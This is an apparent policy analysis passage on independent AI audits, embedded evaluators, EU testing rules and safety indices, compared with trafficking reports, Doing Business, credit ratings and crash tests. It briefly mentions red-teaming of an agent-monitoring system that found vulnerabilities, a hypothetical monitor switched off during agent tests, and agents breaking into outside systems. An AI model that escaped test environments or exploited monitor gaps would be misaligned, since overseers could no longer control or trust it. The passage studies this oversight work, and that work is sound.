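### When the EU Code requires outside testing

The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test each systemic-risk model, in addition to testing it themselves, unless one of two exceptions applies. The AI Act itself does not require this.

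The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The provider has to show, among other things, that the new model does no better on relevant capability benchmarks and has no known differences that would increase the risk. A small update to an existing model might qualify, but a company's most capable model yet normally wouldn't.

The second exception applies if the provider started looking early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't find one. The provider must then treat the lack of outside tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Under either exception, the provider must justify the omission to the AI Office in its Model Report.

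After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, and they can't retaliate against evaluators who test it responsibly. These clauses all concern model tests. The Code does not require a yearly outside audit of whether the company follows its own framework, so a provider could meet the testing rules without anyone like the Illinois auditor examining its records.

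### The companies' own pledges

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more access than any of these rules require. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar pledge within days, promising evaluators "editorial independence". OpenAI already used outside testers to confirm its safety claims, as it explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Embedded evaluators can also examine how a company trains a model and makes decisions about it.

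Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have been less generous in private than in public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

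Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy it pays and already had a joint business group with. On 15 October Anthropic announced a second arrangement, which looks considerably more independent. Six researchers from the nonprofit METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The researchers can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

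METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission, while those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The pledge doesn't fully explain these reviews, because METR (2026) had already reviewed a section of Anthropic's previous risk report in May. On 22 October METR also published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found several new vulnerabilities.

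OpenAI has been slower to embed evaluators. In October it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If staff won't talk, an embedded evaluator could be much less useful, since documents often don't explain why a company made a decision.

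### How auditors differ from index publishers

| | Auditor under SB 315 | METR at Anthropic | Future of Life Institute's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Close to an employee's, with three exceptions | Public documents and survey answers |
| Independence | No financial interest on either side | Set by agreement, not by law | No legal rules; the institute also campaigns for regulation |
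| Payment | The developer pays | No payment, but free access to models | No fee from the companies for a grade |
| Liability | No penalty in the Act; negligence or fraud claims are possible | The agreement and general law | General law, such as defamation |
| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | METR publishes, with narrow redactions | The institute publishes what it chooses |

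The index publisher has the most freedom to publish its findings, but it has the least information to reveal. It can grade companies without their permission, so it can cover Mistral and DeepSeek even if they refuse to cooperate.

SaferAI rated G42's safety framework after helping to write it. If G42 needed an audit of that framework under California law, AB 1405's independence rules would bar SaferAI from doing it.

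### A promise that nobody kept

SaferAI's index gives a developer credit for firm commitments in its framework, such as a promise to monitor every AI agent during testing and stop any that tries to leave the test environment.

In 2029 an Illinois auditor compares the company's list of 20,000 test runs with its monitoring logs and finds no logs for 1,200 of the runs. One team had switched the monitor off because it slowed the tests down.

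SB 315 doesn't define "substantially complied", so the auditor has to judge whether the company did so by monitoring 94% of the runs. If the 1,200 unmonitored runs were all tests of cyberattack skills, the monitor was off when the company most needed it, and the 94% would be misleading. The auditor should report a material deviation and the reason for it.

If the company receives the report on 1 March, it has until 31 March to publish the redacted version. It could reasonably remove details of how the monitor works, but would struggle to justify removing the number of unmonitored runs. The attorney general could then sue the company for breaking its own framework.

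The company would keep its index score until the next edition, when reviewers could use the published audit. The index's publisher would have applied its own method correctly, because it graded the promise and had no access to the logs.

In California the same lapse would violate SB 53, but the public might learn of it only from a whistleblower or after an accident. In the EU, outside evaluators could test the finished model thoroughly without learning that the monitor had been off.

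Audits are better at catching broken commitments than indices are, but a developer with a vaguer framework could pass this part of the audit without monitoring any agents. SaferAI would mark that developer down for the wording, because indices are better at catching weak commitments.

### Should companies choose and pay their auditors?

An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, a problem also seen at credit-rating agencies. SB 315 forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still replace an auditor after a harsh report.

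Illinois's ban on a "financial interest" may also be too narrow. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators signed an open letter opposing the embedding of firms that have other significant business with the same company. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, a clear example, might not count as a financial interest in Illinois, but California's wording explicitly includes business relationships.

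Companies can reply that someone has to pay, and that they pay financial auditors too. Nonprofits can refuse fees but still depend partly on the companies. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and a company with no legal duty to continue could withdraw both. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the developer. Illinois already charges developers for the cost of running its Act, so it could collect audit fees the same way. This would address the incentive better than any rule about fees, though the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

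### Legal protection in return for certification

SB 813 has changed substantially since it was first drafted. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model.

The case for immunity is that it would give companies a strong reason to volunteer for scrutiny and meet a high standard. But a mistaken certificate would leave the people harmed with no one to sue, and developers would look for the most lenient certifier. The legislature dropped the idea. Under the signed law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. A developer can use a good audit in its defence, and a victim can argue that the auditor missed something. This seems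 a sensible compromise to me, although it gives developers a much weaker reason to take part.

### Too few auditors and no settled standards

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of bank examiners. Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of established practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

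Stricter independence rules could make the shortage of evaluators worse. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but a small pool of experts could then cover fewer companies. In the EU, a shortage could excuse a signatory from outside testing under the Code's second exception.

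The lack of standards is a separate problem. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature", saying there were no objective standards for judging auditors' work. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, replied that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. His comparison partly supports Bennett, since financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply. The signed law requires AI auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

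A mid-2026 version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to set minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced ones for safety, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed law has no commission and leaves the agency to consider standards written by others.

How much the lack of settled standards matters depends on the purpose of the audit. Illinois mostly asks auditors to check whether companies did what they promised, so its audits can probably begin without settled standards. The top tier of the federal FRONTIER Act would require assessors to judge whether safety measures are good enough, and experts don't yet agree on how to do that.

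### Does an index score have legal effect?

None of the frontier laws in the EU, California, New York, Illinois or South Korea gives legal effect to an index score. A company doesn't break the law by getting an F, and it wouldn't be protected from a lawsuit by getting an A. An index publisher probably won't need to register under AB 1405, because it grades companies for the public and doesn't audit their legal controls for a client.

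An index's criteria are more likely than its scores to acquire legal force. When California's agency writes its requirements for verification organisations, it must consider criteria published by auditors and other "independent experts". The Future of Life Institute or SaferAI could submit theirs, and the agency could adopt some of them. A victim suing over harm could try to use a low grade as evidence that the developer knew about a weakness. But SB 813 makes only audits expressly relevant, so the judge would have to decide under the ordinary rules of evidence whether to admit the grade.

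## What happened when ratings influenced law in other fields?

Ratings have helped change laws in other fields, most clearly when governments themselves were rated. After the US State Department began grading countries on human trafficking and the World Bank began ranking their business rules, many governments passed laws that would improve their grade or ranking. Credit ratings and car crash tests, like AI safety indices, grade companies or their products. American regulators wrote credit ratings into their rules, and Congress later ordered regulators to remove them. European crash tests were often years ahead of the legal standards.

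### Grading countries on human trafficking

The State Department has published its Trafficking in Persons Report every year since 2001. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst, and in 2004 the department added a watch list just above Tier 3. A country with a low grade can lose American aid, although waivers have made this rare.

When the grading began, fewer than 10% of countries had made trafficking a crime in their own law. Just over a decade later, about 70% had. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Kelley and Simmons tested whether the report had contributed to this, following up to 160 countries between 2000 and 2011. They counted a country as having criminalised trafficking only if its law covered both sex and labour trafficking, protected men, women and children, and set minimum sentences of three to five years.

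Among countries that had not yet criminalised trafficking, those in the trafficking report were an estimated 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to do so in any given year as those outside it. If 3% of the countries outside the report passed a law in some year, about 11% of similar countries inside it would have done so. The estimates come from a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor raises the chance that something happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already.

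The grade mattered too. These are the estimates from one of their models:

| Grade | Chance of criminalising in a given year, compared with a country not in the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 times |

The jump between Tier 2 and the watch list suggests that governments cared about falling below a visible line. A country's first drop to the watch list or Tier 3 had no clear effect in the following year, but by the third year it had roughly doubled the chance of a new law.

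Kelley and Simmons found little sign that the State Department had singled out countries that were about to act anyway. Countries entered the report mainly because they had a serious trafficking problem and enough information about it was available. Low grades went more often to corrupt and undemocratic governments, and less free countries were slower to pass these laws. But countries with low grades were also more likely to have ratified a UN protocol that requires criminalisation. The result held after the researchers controlled for ratification, and when they left out the EU or the first four years of the report.

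Kelley and Simmons don't claim to have proved causation. Countries in Tier 1, the best grade, were more likely to act than those in Tier 2, which is a reason for caution. Kelley and Simmons suggest that Tier 1 countries wanted to keep their status, but these countries may have cared more about trafficking to begin with. The study also measures whether a country passed a law, which is much easier than enforcing one.

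The threat of losing aid seems to have mattered less than the scrutiny. The amount of American aid a country received had little effect by itself, and being in the report influenced even countries that received none. But a government with no aid to lose may still want good relations with the United States, so this doesn't show that a grader without power could have had the same influence.

### Changing the law to climb a ranking

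The World Bank's Doing Business report measured how quickly and cheaply a company could do things such as register, get a building permit and pay its taxes. Its coverage grew from 133 countries to 190, according to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, a review by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. After publishing the data for several years, the Bank added a full ranking in 2006 because its staff expected a single rank to put more pressure on governments.

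Many governments openly tried to improve their ranking. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) counted more than 50 countries with committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, first promised to take the country from around 130th to 50th place and then raised the target to 30th. A month after he announced the plan, officials produced 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly. One resulting reform cut the time needed to register a business from 27 days to one. Modi's government also began ranking India's states, and his finance minister used a low rank to attack a rival before a state election.

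Between 2007 and 2014, countries with reform committees made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 for other countries. They also rose almost twice as many places in the ranking per reform, which suggests that they chose reforms for their effect on it. But governments that already wanted to deregulate had more reason to set up a committee, so this comparison can't separate the ranking's influence from that existing desire.

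Doshi and colleagues therefore also looked for a change in 2006, when the full ranking appeared. They used four measures of how hard it was to start a business, and allowed for the improvement already under way in all four. Two measures, the number of procedures and the cost, improved faster after 2006. The immediate gains were only about 2% and 5%, and the statistical evidence for both was fairly weak. A sharp break was unlikely in any case, because the Bank had introduced ratings and partial rankings gradually. The ranking probably sped up reform, but counting all 3,057 sets of reforms that the Bank recorded would greatly overstate its influence.

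Governments said they wanted a better rank to attract investors, so the researchers tested whether rank influenced 150 American investment professionals. Each read the same four economic facts about an unnamed country. One group also learned that it ranked 30th, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the low rank were about one point less willing to recommend investing than either of the other groups. The high rank made no significant difference compared with no rank. Avoiding a bad result may therefore matter more than earning a good one, which is consistent with large AI developers settling for the middle of Stanford's transparency index. The experiment measured only what investors said about an imaginary country and did not track real investments.

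A better rank also didn't guarantee that doing business became easier. Doshi and colleagues cite research that compared the Bank's measures of formal rules with surveys of companies and found large differences. Some companies in countries that ranked low for building permits got their permits faster than companies in countries that ranked high. An AI index that grades written safety frameworks has the same weakness, because what companies do may differ from what they write.

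### How the World Bank's staff changed the results

Governments valued the ranking so much that they complained to the Bank about it. In 2017 Chinese officials repeatedly told the Bank's leaders that 78th place didn't reflect their country's reforms. The Bank was then negotiating an increase in its capital and needed China's support.

Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) investigated the rankings for the law firm WilmerHale, which the World Bank had hired, and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, found that a leader of the Doing Business team approved the final 2018 report for printing on 16 October 2017, with China in 85th place. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, then asked for ways to improve China's rank. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China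 to 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled that out for political reasons.

The team's leaders instead looked for judgements they could plausibly reverse. They changed three data points, including the credit China got for a law on secured loans, on which experts disagreed. These changes raised China's score by nearly one point, which was enough to move it up seven places. The report came out on 31 October with China in 78th place again.

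Machen and colleagues concluded that pressure from Georgieva and from Kim's staff caused the changes. They found no proof that Kim himself ordered the changes, and they didn't accuse the Chinese officials of acting improperly. KVIA reported that Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

The investigators also found that staff had improperly changed the 2020 edition by raising Saudi Arabia's score to put it above Jordan on a list of the most improved countries, and by leaving out three reforms by Azerbaijan. One likely motive in the Saudi case was to make the Bank's advice look effective, since Saudi Arabia paid the Bank for advice, including on how to do better in Doing Business. Most of the employees interviewed brought up this conflict of interest. SaferAI had a similar conflict, on a much smaller scale,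 when it rated a safety framework that it had helped G42 write.

The problem took years to come out. Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, resigned in January 2018, twelve days after he first made accusations about the report, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. The investigations began only after staff reported irregularities in 2020. Employees told Machen and colleagues that they had feared losing their jobs if they objected. In December 2020 the Bank published corrections for four countries and still planned another edition (World Bank, 2020). It ended the report in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

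The Independent Evaluation Group agreed that rankings strongly motivate governments, but advised the Bank not to make a better score the explicit goal of its projects. Machen and colleagues recommended having people outside the team conduct regular audits and giving researchers the underlying data. The Future of Life Institute already publishes its evidence but not its individual reviewers' grades, so outsiders couldn't easily detect a change like China's to one reviewer's grades.

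### When the law relies on a private grade

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began using ratings from agencies it recognised to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. Other rules used ratings to limit what banks, insurers and money market funds could buy.

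These rules made a rating valuable even to people who didn't trust the agency's opinion. Suppose a rule lets a fund hold only "investment grade" bonds, meaning those rated BBB- or higher. If an agency lowers a bond's rating by one step, from BBB- to BB+, the fund may have to sell it, even if its managers think the agency is wrong. A borrower close to the cutoff would therefore pay a lot to keep an investment-grade rating.

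Until about 1970 the rating agencies sold ratings to investors, but then they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), which switched at different times. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P gave lower ratings to the same bonds than Moody's did. After S&P switched in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came among bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. This is good evidence that charging issuers raised ratings, though it can't show which agency had been more accurate.

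The conflict did far more damage with mortgage securities, which bundle many home loans together. A few large banks brought the agencies much of this business and could take it to a competitor if they didn't like a rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The commission also blamed poor models and a lack of staff, so payment wasn't the only cause.

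In section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and write their own standards of creditworthiness. It wanted investors and regulators to stop relying on ratings in place of their own judgement. The SEC didn't remove ratings from its main rule on money market funds until 2015. Congress did little about the pressure that issuers can put on the rating agencies they pay. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to some securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea. AI developers in Illinois could put similar pressure on the auditors they hire.

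A frontier AI law could rely on an index grade in the same way, for example by exempting companies with at least a B from audits. A developer just below a B would then have a strong reason to lobby the index's publisher, or to fund a more lenient index and ask regulators to recognise it.

### Crash tests beside the legal minimum

A new car model must pass legally required safety tests before it can be sold in the EU. Euro NCAP, an organisation whose members include European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, runs harder tests and awards up to five stars. Euro NCAP ran its frontal crash test at 64 km/h, compared with 56 km/h in the original legal test. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so Euro NCAP's test involved about 31% more energy.

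Euro NCAP published its first crash-test results in February 1997. The Rover 100 got one star for protecting adults, its sales fell, and Rover stopped making it within a year. Some carmakers had complained that no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo did so that July.

Whether the ratings came before the law depends on the feature:

| Feature | Euro NCAP began rating it | EU adopted a requirement | Requirement began for new models |
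|---|---|---|---|
| Protection in frontal crashes | 1997 | 1996 | 1998 |
| Protection of pedestrians | 1997 | 2003 | 2005 |
| Electronic stability control | 2009 | 2009 | 2011 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2014 | 2019 | 2022 |

The EU had already adopted its frontal crash law when the first star ratings came out, so the ratings can't have caused it, though they may have led carmakers to improve earlier and by more than the law required. The ratings came first for emergency braking, which earned carmakers credit five years before the EU decided to require it. By then many cars had it, which presumably made the requirement cheaper and easier to accept.

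Even in car safety, the order of events doesn't prove that Euro NCAP's star ratings changed the law. European safety researchers developed test methods that both Euro NCAP and legislators used, and safety technology was getting cheaper anyway.

Euro NCAP has better evidence than any AI index that its grades correspond to real-world safety. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) examined two-car collisions in Sweden. Cars with three or four stars had about 30% less risk of serious or fatal injury than cars with two stars or no rating, but there was no such difference for minor injuries. By contrast, the AI Safety Index's ranking poorly predicted which companies' agents would break into outside systems.

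Carmakers can pay for their own cars to be tested, but this does less harm than it does in credit rating, because the score comes mainly from physical measurements made under published rules. Euro NCAP also keeps making its tests harder. The Fiat Punto had five stars in 2005 and none when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017.

### Which conditions do AI indices meet?

In the three cases where ratings had influence without legal force, they shared several features that AI safety indices have only in part:

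| | Trafficking report | Doing Business | Euro NCAP | AI safety indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | US government | World Bank | Group including governments and motoring clubs | Nonprofits and a university |
| What a bad result can cost | Reputation and possibly American aid | Investment and some aid | Car sales | Reputation; perhaps some business customers |
| What earns a better result | Mainly a new law and its enforcement | Fewer days, steps and fees | Better results in physical tests | Mainly better documents and more disclosure |
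| How often it appears | Yearly since 2001 | Almost yearly from 2003 to 2019 | Regularly since 1997 | Several editions since 2023 |

The main strength of AI indices is that they are published repeatedly, but they are still new. If legislators respond to low grades as slowly as governments did after the State Department first demoted them, the first AI Safety Index, published in late 2024, might not have a visible effect until late 2027. Frequent changes to the criteria also make it harder for a company to show that it has improved.

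Some index targets are much clearer than others. Stanford's transparency index gives a point for each specific disclosure, so a company knows exactly what to disclose, and many companies made such disclosures in 2024. Publishing a safety framework is almost as clear a target. But a company with an F for existential safety can't raise its grade by completing a short list of tasks, because nobody knows how to show that AI beyond human abilities is under control.

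AI safety indices differ most from these earlier ratings in the consequences of a bad grade. The Rover 100 lost buyers, and governments feared losing investors, but there is little evidence that a frontier developer has lost many customers or much funding because of a low safety grade. This could change if large businesses or governments refused to buy from companies below a certain grade. That would make the indices more influential, but it would also create the pressure that distorted credit ratings.

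### Rating governments and rating companies

The trafficking report and Doing Business graded the people who could change the law. A minister embarrassed by a low grade could propose a bill and take credit for the improvement, as Pakistan's interior ministry did when the State Department moved the country off its watch list. An AI company with a low grade can change its own practices, but its grade affects the law only if legislators, who received no grade, decide to act.

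An AI developer may also accept a low grade and lobby against the law that would force it to improve, because delaying a model for more testing might give competitors an advantage. A country doesn't usually face that risk when it makes trafficking a crime. The developer could instead want a law that binds its competitors too, in which case the terms of the bill would matter more than the grade.

Euro NCAP is therefore the closest precedent for AI. Its ratings could persuade companies to adopt a practice voluntarily, and legislators could then require it at less cost. But Euro NCAP tested the cars itself, while the AI Safety Index relies mainly on what companies publish. Independent benchmarks such as Gray Swan's are closer to crash tests, although a good result covers only the attacks the testers tried.

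Someone could also grade governments on their frontier AI laws. A yearly ranking of American states might embarrass a governor who had removed an audit requirement from a bill, which an F for Mistral would not do. The graders would first need to decide what a good law contains. When the State Department rated countries on trafficking, it could point to a UN protocol that already required them to criminalise it. No treaty specifies whether governments should require audits, as Illinois does, outside testing, as the EU Code does, or neither, so a low-ranked state could reasonably dispute the criteria.
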